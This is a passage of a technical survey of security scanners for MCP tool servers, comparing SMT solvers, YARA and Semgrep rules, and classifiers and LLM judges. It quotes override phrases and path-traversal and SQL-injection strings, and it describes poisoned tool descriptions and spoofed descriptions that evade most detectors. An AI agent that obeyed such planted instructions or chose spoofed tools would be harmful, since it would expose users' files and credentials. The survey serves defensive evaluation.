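| `.` | `t` | one dot |
| `.t` | `x` | none |
| `.tx` | `t` | none |
| `.txt` | the end of the string | none |

After a dot, the pattern allows only a `t`, so a second dot cannot follow. The first row also rules out a leading slash. These seven rows cover paths of every length, which testing sample paths could not do.

The fourth pattern begins with a lookahead, which checks the text ahead without consuming it. This one forbids two dots in a row anywhere in the string. Z3's translator raises an error for lookaheads, and Veanes (2024) noted in *On Symbolic Derivatives and Transition Regexes* that SMT solvers did not support them. A person can avoid the problem here by splitting the pattern into two conditions that solvers handle well: the string contains only allowed characters, and it does not contain `..`. The answer is still "satisfiable",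 because `/etc/passwd` meets both conditions.

Backreferences are harder to analyze. The pattern `^([a-z]+)/\1\.txt$` requires the file to have the same name as its folder, so it accepts `work/work.txt` and rejects `work/home.txt`. A finite automaton cannot check this because it would have to store a name of unlimited length. A scanner can still replace `\1` with `[a-z]+`, which produces a looser pattern that accepts every string the original does and more. If the looser pattern accepts no dangerous strings, neither does the original. If the solver finds a dangerous string that the looser pattern accepts, the scanner has to test it against the original, and if the original rejects it, the result is inconclusive.

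Most patterns cause no such difficulty. Köhnen (2023), in *Witness Generation for JSON Schema Patterns*, examined 82,094 JSON Schema files from GitHub, about a fifth of which contained patterns. Köhnen's program converted 97 percent of the 3,232 distinct patterns into a form suitable for automata. Another 2.4 percent contained lookaheads, lookbehinds (the same kind of condition on earlier text) or word boundaries, and the rest were invalid. The program treats backreferences as ordinary characters, so a converted pattern does not always keep its meaning. The files came from all kinds of software, and lookaheads may well be more common in patterns meant to stop path traversal, since "contains no two dots in a row" is awkward to write without one.

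### What "satisfiable" leaves open

A satisfiable result shows that the schema permits a string in the set B. The result is the same for handlers A and B because neither appears in the formula.

The witness may also be harmless. The solver can return any string that fits, such as `../notes/shopping.txt` or `/`, which is a folder that `read_note` couldn't open as a file. B contains these strings because it is defined by how dangerous paths usually look, not by where they lead on a particular machine. To confirm a finding, someone has to turn the witness into a real attack and run it against the server.

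munio's home page shows a sample scan with a critical finding for the `path` argument of a file server's `read_file` tool. The finding includes the line "Z3 proof: pattern bypassed by ../../etc/passwd". MCP's reference Filesystem server relies on a check in its handler to keep callers inside the allowed folders. A schema finding about a server of that kind cannot show whether the check works, and the word "bypassed" suggests a successful attack that nobody has carried out.

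### What "unsatisfiable" depends on

The solver proves that no path accepted by the third schema contains `../` or begins with a slash. That proof protects handler A only if the server enforces the schema, and the Python and TypeScript SDKs do not enforce it faithfully by default.

The solver and the server must also interpret the pattern in the same way. According to JSON Schema's *Regular Expressions*, patterns follow the JavaScript dialect (ECMA-262), but few tools support all of it. A common source of disagreement is the dollar sign, `$`, which matches only at the end of the string in JavaScript but also matches just before a final line break in Python. OpenSSF's *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation* traces the looser meaning to Perl, which keeps the line break when it reads a line of text.

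A test file in the JSON Schema test suite, hosted on MetaCPAN, requires the pattern `^abc$` to reject `abc` followed by a line break. According to a note in the file, the string matches in Python. jedie (2023) reported in *Validating "slug" and deny line ending and the end* that Python's jsonschema library has this problem and accepts `foo` followed by a line break. The project labelled the report as not a bug.

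Z3's translator drops `$` and requires the whole string to match. This follows JavaScript's meaning of `$`, so a Python server may accept strings that the proof doesn't cover. The difference matters little for `read_note`, since there is probably no file named `shopping.txt` with a line break at the end. It could matter for a tool that writes its argument into a log file or an email header, where a line break has a special meaning.

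Unanchored patterns can cause a worse error. In JSON Schema, `[a-z]+` accepts any string that contains a lowercase letter. If a scanner passes that pattern to Z3's translator unchanged, Z3 checks only strings made up entirely of lowercase letters. It correctly finds that none of them contains `../`, and the scanner wrongly reports a proof that the pattern is safe, when the pattern doesn't block `../` at all. The scanner has to add "any text" on both sides of the pattern first. Köhnen found no anchor in 492 of the 3,140 patterns that the program could convert, about one in six, so a scanner would often meet this case.

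Finally, the result is only as good as B. According to its documentation, munio checks for path traversal by searching for an accepted string that contains `../`. The pattern `^[a-z/]+$` passes this check because it allows no dots, but it accepts `/etc/passwd`, which handler A opens. On Windows, an attacker could use `..\` instead of `../`.

Encodings also make it hard to list every web address that should be blocked. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes a flaw in auth-fetch-mcp, a server that fetches web pages for an agent. The server blocked private addresses, but an attacker could write the machine's own address as `[::ffff:127.0.0.1]`, which embeds an IPv4 address in an IPv6 one. The address parser rewrote this as `[::ffff:7f00:1]`, which the check did not recognize as private. The list of private addresses was incomplete, and a solver using the same list would have missed this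 address too.

A scanner could depend less on such lists by adapting a method from Zelkova. Zelkova's users can write a policy that describes the most access they are willing to allow, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy stays within it. To do the same for a schema, a scanner could replace B with "every string outside the safe set". If the safe set contains only names made of lowercase letters followed by `.txt`, then absolute paths, backslashes and unfamiliar encodings all count as dangerous, even if nobody thought to list them.

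Symbolic links also defeat this version. Beber reported them in *EscapeRoute* as one way out of the Filesystem server's folders. Whether a path is safe can depend on what is on the disk, so no set of strings separates safe paths from dangerous ones.

### Timeouts and unknown answers

Solvers sometimes fail to produce a result. Backes and colleagues point out that wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, a class for which no known method is fast in every case. Still, Zelkova solved 99 percent of a sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first result. If time runs out, or if a policy contains something Zelkova cannot translate, it returns "unknown".

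Some questions that look simple are hard for solvers. Backes and colleagues asked whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each star stands for any text. None does, because the first star in the second pattern can absorb the extra `b`, but neither Z3 nor CVC4, another leading solver, could determine this in 2018. The Amazon team therefore added its own automata-based solver. It was the fastest on only 525 of a million satisfiable queries and on none of a million unsatisfiable ones, but the other solvers never finished on many of those 525.

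An "unknown" result gives no information about the schema. If a scanner prints only its findings, "unknown" and "unsatisfiable" both appear as a blank, although only "unsatisfiable" is a proof. In munio's *Architecture*, an early design for runtime protection treats a solver error as a violation and blocks the call. That policy is cautious for a gate, but in a scanner it would produce false alarms, so it is better to list unanswered questions separately.

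### munio's five checks

munio's solver layer is optional, and the standard installation leaves Z3 out. munio's *Scanner* puts the cost of the layer at about 50 milliseconds. It contains five checks.

| Check | munio reports a finding if |
|---|---|
| Path traversal | the schema accepts a string containing `../` |
| SSRF | the schema accepts a web address that points to an internal machine |
| Command injection | the schema accepts a string with characters that have a special meaning in a command line |
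| Contradiction | the pattern and the length limit together leave no valid value |
| Unsafe fixed value | a list of allowed values includes something like `../` or `file://` |

The contradiction check is the only one in which "unsatisfiable" is the bad result. It would flag a pattern that requires at least ten letters combined with a limit of five characters. This is a bug because no valid call exists, but it doesn't help an attacker. The check for unsafe fixed values needs no solver because a program can read the list.

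For the others, munio first tries known attack strings against the pattern in ordinary Python, then turns to Z3. This order is sensible, but it means many of the easy findings don't depend on Z3. Both satisfiable schemas in the first two rows of the `read_note` table accept the standard attack string `../../etc/passwd`, so a regular expression test is enough to expose them.

munio rates findings from this layer at 0.95 to 1.0 and labels them "mathematical proof". The rating is fair if it refers to the statement that the schema accepts a certain string. But munio's way of merging results makes it easy to mistake for the chance that the server is vulnerable. When several layers report the same type of attack on the same tool, munio keeps one finding with the highest confidence. For `read_note`, the plain rule about missing patterns and the solver check would both report path traversal. Installing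 Z3 could therefore raise the confidence of the combined finding to at least 0.95 without revealing anything new about either handler.

munio also has a gate that checks each tool call before it reaches the server, and here its developers have stopped using the solver. In the early design, the harder rules went to Z3 while the call waited, at a cost of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. In version 0.2.0, which munio released in July 2026, the gate runs without Z3. The solver remains in the scanner and in a tool that checks policies before deployment, where, according to the developers, satisfiability is the real problem and speed matters less.

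The reasoning is sound, because a scanner has to consider every argument that someone might send, while a gate only checks the one that was sent. Testing whether `../../etc/passwd` contains `../` is a simple text comparison, which takes under a hundredth of a millisecond by munio's own timing. The gate can still check some rules when a value is missing, such as a limit on cost times quantity. If the cost is 20, the budget is 150 and the quantity is somewhere from 1 to 10, the gate only has to try the largest quantity to find that the total could reach 200. munio won't load rules that are too complex for this method.

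### The scan of 763 servers

In March 2026 munio scanned 763 public MCP servers with seven layers of analysis, including Z3. The servers came from the npm package registry and a public list of MCP projects. munio started each one without credentials, so the scan excluded servers that required a login. By munio's count, more than 5,000 servers existed at the time.

| Tier | Findings | Servers affected |
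|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | about 2,300 | 243 (31%) |
| Risky combinations of tools | about 7,400 | about 350 (46%) |
| Schema quality | about 17,800 | 590 (77%) |

About 26,000 more findings were informational, such as missing descriptions. These and the schema quality findings made up 82 percent of the total and, according to munio, are not exploitable vulnerabilities.

The exploitable tier consisted of 1,571 path traversal findings, 312 command injections, 235 cases of SSRF and 179 tool descriptions with hidden instructions. munio calls path traversal the most common real vulnerability it found, but it counted any path argument with no pattern to reject `../`. In its published example, the schema has no pattern, and Z3 returned `../../../etc/passwd`. By that criterion, the notes server would have been in the exploitable tier with either handler. munio adds that many of the affected tools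 pass the path to a file-reading function without checking it, but doesn't say how many.

munio itself describes the 31 percent as an upper bound, because some servers validate arguments in their code even though their schemas do not. This is a useful correction to the word "exploitable", but the figure is an upper bound only on how many servers have flaws among those the scan flagged. The true share of vulnerable servers could be higher. A server with a strict schema that it never enforces would pass the path check, and so would one whose only flaw involves symbolic links.

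munio reports that the scan led to one published CVE and that several other reports are under review. The CVE concerns a server for searching CKAN open-data portals, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) classifies it as SSRF. As CVELogic's *CVE-2026-33060* explains, several of the server's tools accepted a `base_url` argument and sent requests to that address without validating it, so they could reach internal networks and the address that serves cloud credentials. A rule that flags unrestricted URL arguments could have identified the same tools.

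### Where a solver adds something

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk by people who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that its formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. Solvers seem even less necessary for today's tool schemas. munio found that most servers accept arbitrary strings with no pattern, length limit or fixed list of values. For those servers, a rule that checks for a missing pattern gives the same answer as Z3 and is easier to understand.

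A solver becomes more useful as schemas improve. Suppose that the notes folder has a subfolder called `work`, and the schema for `read_note` restricts paths to it with the pattern `^work/[a-z./]+\.txt$`. The pattern rejects `../../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd`, so a scanner that tries only familiar attacks finds nothing. A solver can return `work/../.txt`. This path stays inside the notes folder, but it shows that the pattern allows `../` after the prefix. A tester can then build `work/../../../home/ana/passwords.txt`, which handler A would open if that file existed.

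Solvers also help when several conditions interact. A Model Context Protocol proposal to allow more of JSON Schema gives the example of a tool that looks something up by either an identifier or a name. If the schema has a strict pattern for one and a loose pattern for the other, a rule that finds the strict pattern could pass the tool, while a solver has to consider both. Two patterns may also each allow dangerous strings even though no dangerous string matches both. If the schema requires both patterns, a rule that checks them one at a time would raise a false alarm.

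In another example from Backes and colleagues, a condition in an Amazon policy is meant to allow messages to a queue only from one named source. Because the condition has the prefix `ForAllValues`, it also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages. A person skimming the policy would see the restriction and could easily think the queue is private. A JSON Schema pattern without `"type": "string"` is easy to misread in the same way. A solver catches that mistake only if its formula covers every kind of JSON value. The `read_note` query above would miss it because it declares `path` to be a string.

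## Pattern rules: matching known signs of danger

A pattern rule is a fixed test on text or code. It might look for "ignore previous instructions" in a tool description, or for `shell=True`, a Python setting that passes a command to the operating system's shell. The scanner reports a finding wherever the pattern occurs. It doesn't trace where a value came from or check whether an attacker can control it, so a finding means only that the server contains something that often accompanies a flaw.

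### What rules read

The simplest rules search tool descriptions for keywords or regular expressions, and small changes in wording can greatly alter their results. Decoy's *We tightened our scanner's regex* (2026) describes a rule that looked for certain verbs followed by "instructions", "directives" or "commands". It matched "Ignore previous instructions" but also "Follow the instructions in the tool description exactly", so the scanner reported poisoning in MCP's own reference servers. Decoy limited the verbs to "ignore", "disregard", "override" and "forget", and the false alarms on four of these servers disappeared. But none of the four had a poisoned description, so the rescan couldn't measure how many attacks the narrower rule misses.

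Many scanners write their rules in YARA, a language that malware researchers use. According to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a study of malicious instructions in add-ons for agents, YARA rules work on text strings, byte sequences, regular expressions and Boolean conditions. This short example looks for a description that mentions both a private key file and an action:

```
rule key_file_in_description {
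  strings:
    $key  = ".ssh/id_rsa"
    $verb = /read|open|send/ nocase
  condition:
    $key and $verb
}
```

The rule matches "First read ~/.ssh/id_rsa", but it also matches "Never read ~/.ssh/id_rsa" and misses "First read the user's private key". Cisco's *MCP Scanner* includes YARA rules and lets users add their own. It can check a saved copy of the tool list, so the server doesn't have to run during the scan.

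A rule has to read a handler's code to find flaws in it. Snyk gives the example of a package-lookup tool that has a short, accurate description but whose handler inserts the package name into a shell command.

Some rules match the code's text directly, while others match its syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, uses the syntax tree. Its *Rule pattern syntax* explains that `...` in a pattern stands for any sequence of arguments and a name such as `$X` stands for any expression. Semgrep also recognizes a function imported under another name, which a text search would miss.

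Other rules check configuration files. Some flag start commands such as `npx -y notes-server`, which names a package but no version, so the host may run a new release that nobody has examined. Others look for passwords and access tokens. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that these files are in predictable places, so a flaw like handler A's also exposes the credentials in them. *mcpscan*, a scanner for servers and agent settings, reports a token written directly into a file but accepts a reference to an environment variable. *mcp-triage* looks for secrets without making network calls, a sensible precaution for a program that handles them.

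A configuration file doesn't always match what the server does. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran a configuration scanner on 10 remote servers, and it reported that seven had no authentication. Four of the seven were open to anyone, but the other three required credentials that their configuration didn't mention.

### A rule for handler A

This Semgrep rule looks for code that joins a variable to a folder path and opens the result in the same expression:

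```yaml
rules:
  - id: joined-path-opened
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: Opens a path built from $PATH
    patterns:
      - pattern: open(os.path.join(..., $PATH), ...)
      - pattern-not: open(os.path.join(..., "..."), ...)
```

The last line excludes hard-coded file names. The rule matches handler A and correctly does not match handler B, but it cannot detect B's folder check. It does not match B only because B joins the path on one line and opens it on another.

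To see this, replace the last line of handler B with the one from handler A:

```python
def read_note(path):
    root = os.path.realpath("/srv/notes")
    real = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, path))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, real]) != root:
        raise ValueError("outside the notes folder")
    return open(os.path.join("/srv/notes/", path)).read()
```

This version is as safe as B, since the check still runs first. The rule reports it anyway. It misses the next version, which has the same flaw as handler A but uses Python's newer `pathlib` library:

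```python
def read_note(path):
    return pathlib.Path("/srv/notes", path).read_text()
```

A broader rule could match every call to `open` whose argument isn't fixed in the code. The table compares the two rules.

| Version of `read_note` | Flawed? | Original rule | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler A | yes | warns | warns |
| Handler A, with the join and `open` on separate lines | yes | silent | warns |
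| Handler A, with `pathlib` | yes | silent | silent |
| Handler B | no | silent | warns |
| Handler B, with the last line of A | no | warns | warns |

Each rule classifies two of the five versions correctly, because broadening the rule finds one more flaw but also raises a false alarm about handler B. A third pattern could cover `pathlib`, but no list of patterns for opening files will separate the safe versions from the flawed ones. Telling them apart requires tracing `path` through the code to see whether it passes an adequate check, which is the purpose of data-flow analysis.

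### Where rules are reliable

Pattern rules are fast. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports that a rule-based scanner checked a small test tool in under two seconds. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) applied 31 regular expressions to 248,817 files from 13,051 repositories. Rules also give the same result each time they run on the same files, so a project can use them to block risky changes automatically. Each finding includes the rule and the matching text, so a reviewer can see at once why the scanner raised it.

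Pattern rules can also find things that people overlook. *mcpscan* reports invisible characters in tool descriptions, such as zero-width spaces, which can hide instructions from a human reader but not from the model. Rules can detect a known character or a known vulnerable version of a library with near certainty because they only have to check the text. Rules also find real flaws in code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which compares scanners on 100 servers, reports 22 confirmed flaws that both Semgrep and its own system found.

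Precision varies widely with the type of finding. Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand in each of seven classes. SpiderRating's *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers* reports precision for another rule-based scanner, based on 10,970 findings that its makers checked. The two scanners define their classes somewhat differently, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Type of finding | Precision, Kraishan | Precision, SpiderRating |
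|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 93% | not given |
| Path traversal | not given | 76% |
| SSRF | 71% | 66% |
| Exposed secrets | 38% | 3% |
| Command injection | 17% | 32% |
| Prompt injection | not given | 1% |

Kraishan's explanation is that rules do well when a short piece of text is enough to show whether a flaw exists, and badly when that depends on how the program later uses a value. The missing version number fits this explanation because the rule only has to read the file. But the 93 percent figure is the chance that the version really isn't fixed, and most such servers will never receive a malicious update. SpiderRating's result for path traversal fits the explanation less well, though it rests on only 67 findings.

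A clean result may mean only that the rules don't cover the server's programming language. Huang and colleagues tested their scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its rules flagged risks in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the code analysis supported only Python.

The scanner also detected 367 of 491 samples from MCPTox, the tool-poisoning benchmark. The paper describes this as a 100 percent detection rate when the samples contain explicit signs of a capability, but that is nearly true by definition for a scanner that looks for those signs. Many of the matches were for abilities that harmless tools also have, such as writing files, and the paper gives no false positive rate.

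### Cisco's rules against working attacks

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested Cisco's YARA rules on attacks they built and ran. They altered the source code of 31 real MCP servers to imitate a compromised package. They then recorded an agent's actions as it worked with the servers in isolated containers, so they knew in which sessions an attack had taken effect. They ran version 4.8.1 of the scanner offline, with all ten of its rule sets, on the tool lists from 1,907 sessions, and counted a session as flagged if any rule matched.

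The published results cover 1,871 sessions. An attack took effect in 731 of them, and the scanner flagged 116 of these, a recall of 15.9 percent. It also flagged 16.3 percent of the other 1,140 sessions. About 38 percent of the flagged sessions therefore contained a working attack, compared with 39 percent of all sessions, so a warning did not help a user tell whether a session was dangerous.

The false positive rate may make the scanner look worse than it is. The 1,140 sessions include some in which the server had been altered but the attack never took effect. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description that the agent did not act on, King and colleagues counted this as a false alarm. This way of counting does not explain the low recall, but the 731 sessions repeat a much smaller number of attacks, so missing one attack can mean missing many sessions.

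Of the 82 different attacks, 52 left the tool list unchanged. Some of these, for example, read a credentials file during an otherwise normal call. No method that reads only the tool list could find these 52, so this part of the result is little evidence of how well YARA works. Rules that read the source code might have found some of them.

The remaining attacks did change the tool list, but often in words the rules didn't cover. One of Cisco's rule sets matches phrases such as "sidenote required", and `sidenote` is the name of the argument in Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool. King and colleagues instead wrote descriptions such as "every read MUST first read", followed by the location of a private key. The short YARA rule above would match that description because it contains the key's file name, but an attacker could rephrase it again. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*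 (2026) similarly found that no single feature of a description marks it as malicious.

The team also tried Falco, a program that applies rules to what software does while it runs. They adapted its default rules to their recordings, and every session triggered at least one, whether or not it contained an attack. These rules are meant for ordinary servers, where starting a shell or reading `/etc/passwd` is suspicious, but the agent did both during normal work.

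### What reviewers found behind the warnings

Cankurt ran an earlier version of Cisco's scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools and reviewed all 27 findings. Only six were genuine concerns. Eight were ordinary instructions about how to use a tool, ten described what the tool was built to do, and three were plain errors. In one error, a rule meant to catch the theft of personal data matched the word "name" in a description of project details.

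All eight findings about instructions came from a rule that matches phrases such as "you must call this tool". It flagged a legitimate tool in context7, a popular documentation server, because the tool's description tells the model to call it before another tool. The same family of rules missed the rephrased attacks in King and colleagues' test because the attacks avoided the phrases it matches.

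About 78 percent of the warnings were wrong, which corresponds to a precision of 22 percent. Cankurt calls the 78 percent a false positive rate, but the false positive rate as defined earlier was at most about 5 percent, since there were 21 wrong warnings and more than 400 harmless tools. The count of six correct warnings is also uncertain, because one of them concerns a database query tool that Cankurt elsewhere lists as a false positive.

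getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers* describes a similar exercise on source code. Its scanner applied 14 regular expressions to 19 popular repositories and produced 862 findings, most of which turned out to be false alarms. Many were in test files or in copies of other people's libraries. Another was in MCP's official Python SDK, where the scanner rated this line critical:

```python
subprocess.run([cmd, "--version"], check=True, shell=True)
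```

The line uses the shell, but `cmd` can only be one of three names written into the program, so an attacker cannot insert a command.

The scanner also gave each repository a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more findings. Eight repositories scored 100, and none had a critical flaw in the code that users run. A database server with a serious SQL injection flaw scored 73. The scanner had found the flaw, but anyone who started with the highest scores would have reviewed eight other repositories first.

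A score of 0 did not guarantee safety either. Two of the three repositories that scored 0 were written in Go, but the rules were designed mainly for JavaScript and Python. getcommit.dev acknowledges that its scanner would have missed a flaw in another Go program that let attackers take over a web server with two requests and no password.

Some of these false alarms are easy to prevent. getcommit.dev decided to exclude bundled libraries and treat test code separately, and Cisco's scanner for agent skills lets users turn off certain rules in documentation files. These measures don't help when the matching code is in the handler and does what the tool's author intended.

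### Tools that are dangerous by design

A rule for shell commands will match any tool whose purpose is to run shell commands. getcommit.dev argues that this is no more a vulnerability than a database tool accepting SQL queries. Nine of Cankurt's 27 findings concerned one browser-control server, which the scanner flagged for actions such as taking screenshots and running JavaScript. Security tools also trigger false alarms, because their code contains the patterns that scanners look for. When SpiderRating's scanner checked the code of Cisco's scanner, it produced 145 false alarms and one correct finding.

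Prompt injection can make an agent misuse a powerful tool even if the tool's code has no mistakes. Cankurt raises this concern about desktop-commander, whose file search could help an attacker locate private keys, and about a database server that can run arbitrary SQL. These two servers account for most of the six genuine concerns, but Cankurt didn't test whether an agent could be led to misuse them.

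It's hard to see why running arbitrary SQL counts as a genuine concern when running arbitrary JavaScript in the user's browser does not. Counting only programming mistakes would probably leave fewer than six real problems among the 27 findings, while counting every power that a manipulated agent could abuse might give as many as sixteen.

Much of the disagreement would go away if scanners reported flaws, which the server's author should repair, separately from capabilities, which the user should consider before installing the server. Huang and colleagues' scanner lists capabilities, such as reading files or running commands, and recommends ways to limit them, for example by giving the server access only to the folders it needs. Both of the notes server's handlers can read files. Following the advice would prevent handler A from reaching private keys, and handler B would work as before.

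SpiderRating instead lowers its confidence in a finding that matches the main purpose of a security tool. This removes many false alarms, but a malicious author could exploit it by presenting a server as a security tool. Extending the rule to other kinds of tools could also hide honest mistakes. The database server that scored 73 was supposed to accept SQL, but its only protection was a check that each query began with `SELECT`. The text `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE users;` passes that check and deletes a table. A scanner that dismissed SQL findings in every database tool would have missed this flaw.

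## Learned classifiers and language models as judges

A pattern rule covers only the wording its author thought of. Machine learning gives scanners two ways to detect threats without relying on exact wording. A classifier trained on tool descriptions that people have labeled malicious or harmless gives each new description a score. A general language model can instead act as a judge. The scanner prompts it in plain language to assess whether a description, or the code behind it, looks dangerous, and the model returns a verdict, often with reasons.

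### From a description to a score

A classifier handles a description in three steps.

1. It converts the text into a list of numbers. One method counts short runs of characters, called character n-grams. The word "read" contains `re`, `ea` and `ad`, then `rea` and `ead`, then the whole word. Another method uses an embedding, in which a neural network reads the text and produces several hundred numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning.
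2. A linear layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until malicious examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.
3. The scanner compares the score with a threshold and issues a finding if the score is higher.

If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the numbers from the first step, $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the weights and $b$ the constant, then

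$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}.$$

Suppose a classifier counts only four words. It gives "must" a weight of 2.1, "before" 0.9, "get" −1.2 and "details" −0.8, and adds a constant of −1. "Get the details of a note" totals −3, which converts to a score of 0.05. "You must call this tool before any other" totals 2, which converts to 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the scanner would flag the second sentence, although legitimate servers such as context7 contain similar instructions. With a threshold of 0.9, it would pass that sentence but also miss any attack that scored 0.88.

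munio has one classifier of each type. For English it uses an embedding network called E5-small-v2 followed by a linear layer, trained on more than 2,100 malicious and 6,000 harmless tool descriptions. For other languages it counts runs of two to five characters and adds 20 features of the text's structure. This method doesn't need to know where words begin, which helps with languages such as Chinese that put no spaces between them. The training data for this second model consisted of 397,000 samples that a machine had translated into 188 languages, so it may do less well on attacks that a native speaker would phrase differently. It takes under 0.3 milliseconds per description, against about 12 for the English model.

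munio reports an F1 score of 0.995 for the English model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both must have been close to 100 percent on the test data. The false positive rate also depends on the mix of that data. If precision and recall are both 99.5 percent, the false positive rate is 0.5 percent when malicious and harmless descriptions are equally common, but about 0.17 percent when there are three harmless ones for each malicious one.

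### MCP-Guard: rules, a classifier and a judge

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines all three methods in one filter between an agent and its servers. Pattern rules run first and reject obvious attacks in about two milliseconds. A classifier then scores whatever the rules let through. It uses a multilingual version of E5, and retraining the whole network on attack data, not just the last layer, raised its accuracy from 65 to 96 percent.

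The last stage is a language model that acts as a security auditor. It reads the tool description without seeing the earlier results and must answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it answers "unsure", the filter blocks the tool if the classifier's score is above a threshold (the paper suggests 0.45).

The team tested the stages on a fifth of its data and published the results as percentages, which work out to the following counts for 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions.

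| Method | Attacks found (of 432) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 621) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 168 | 4 |
| Classifier | 404 | 14 |
| Rules and classifier | 406 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 419 | 36 |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 |

The classifier found far more attacks than the rules did. Adding the judge cut missed attacks from 26 to 2 but raised false positives from 17 to 40, so total errors hardly changed. Xing and colleagues describe the judge as a way to minimize false positives, but it increased them in their own test.

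Accuracy also depends heavily on which language model is the judge. Eight models, each working alone with the same question, had accuracies from 40 percent (Gemma 7B) to 95 percent (GPT-4o-mini). "Checked by a language model" therefore means very little unless the model is named. Most of the eight were small models that are now old, so the range is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

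For comparison, Xing and colleagues ran MCP-Scan, Invariant Labs' scanner, with GPT-4o-mini. It found 370 of the 432 attacks and raised one false alarm. They count its lower recall against it, which is reasonable if attacks are common, but if attacks are rare, raising only one false alarm may matter more than missing 60 more attacks.

The test attacks also came from the same sources as the training attacks. The team built its collection from public lists of attack strings and text it prompted GPT-4 to write, then split the collection into training and test sets. The results therefore measure how well MCP-Guard detects more attacks of the kinds in its training data.

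### Perfect scores on 142 descriptions

Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues compared trained classifiers directly with rules in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (April 2026). Their dataset had 1,440 descriptions, including 485 poisoned ones from MCPTox. The harmless ones came from popular servers on GitHub, including some by Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and the team read through them to check for attacks.

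They set aside a tenth of the descriptions for the final test before generating more training data, so that no paraphrase of a test item could end up in the training set. They then translated the remaining descriptions into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and back into English, and kept the paraphrases that differed enough from the originals. This gave them nearly 4,000 examples.

They trained three models. The simplest was a support vector classifier, which draws a linear boundary between the two classes using weighted word counts. The second was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads the text in both directions. The third was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To compare these models with rules, they ran the unmodified YARA rules from Cisco's MCP Scanner.

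| Method | Attacks found (of 48) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's YARA rules | 10 | 6 |
| BERT before training on this task | 2 | 16 |
| Each of the three trained models | 48 | 0 |

Mattsson and colleagues had planned to add machine learning to a rule-based scanner. After these results, they concluded that combining the two was unnecessary and that the trained models make existing methods such as YARA rules "largely obsolete".

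The data supports a narrower conclusion. A support vector classifier working from word counts did as well as BERT, which is suspicious, and the researchers themselves suggest that the task may be relatively trivial for advanced models. Every attack came from one research project and every harmless description came from somewhere else, so a classifier could do well by recognizing how the MCPTox team writes. The words "must", "should" and "will" made BERT more likely to label a description malicious, while "get", "about" and "details" made it more likely to label one harmless. Words for dangerous actions, such as "delete" and "execute", were not among the most influential. This pattern fits attacks that consist of instructions to the model, but it also fits any honest description written in a commanding tone.

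The test set was also small. A classifier with an actual false positive rate of 3 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 94 harmless descriptions. The perfect result therefore rules out a bad false positive rate, but the actual rate could be anywhere from excellent to unusable on a large registry.

A better test would be to train the models on MCPTox and then test them on attacks written by another team. Mattsson and colleagues expect their models to struggle with descriptions very different from the training data. They also tried their tool on Claude Skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents. The tool had some effect, but they concluded that an effective detector would need examples of malicious skills.

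The comparison shows that unmodified keyword rules are weak against poisoned descriptions. King and colleagues also found that Cisco's rules had low recall on a different set of attacks. But calling rules "obsolete" is an overstatement, because they also check configuration files, library versions and source code, which none of these models examines.

### Descriptions that only persuade

An attacker doesn't have to put a harmful instruction in a tool's description. In tool spoofing, the harmful action is in the handler. The attacker publishes a tool that appears to do the same job as a legitimate one and writes a description that makes agents prefer it. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, October 2026) studied descriptions that a language model had optimized both to attract agents and to read naturally.

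The method, TSA, got the agent to pick the spoofed tool from ten options in about 88 percent of tests on two benchmarks. Its descriptions also worked on models not used in the optimization, including GPT-5. Twenty people ranked sets of descriptions by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where 6 is least suspicious, TSA's descriptions averaged 4.00 and the genuine ones 4.03.

The team then ran five detectors on these descriptions and on those from earlier attacks. MCP-Scan, MCP-Shield and MCP-Guard combine keyword rules with a language model or a classifier, while GAPMA-D and LLM Detector rely only on a language model. The table gives detection rates for three of the attacks, first on the TSABench benchmark and then on MetaTool.

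| Detector | Description inside an "IMPORTANT" tag | ToolHijacker (commands such as "always choose") | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scan | 100% / 100% | 2.12% / 8.51% | 0% / 2.12% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MCP-Guard | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2.12% | 0% / 6.36% |
| GAPMA-D | 4.25% / 0% | 8.51% / 8.51% | 4.25% / 2.12% |
| LLM Detector | 90.1% / 71.7% | 85.3% / 78.7% | 0% / 0% |

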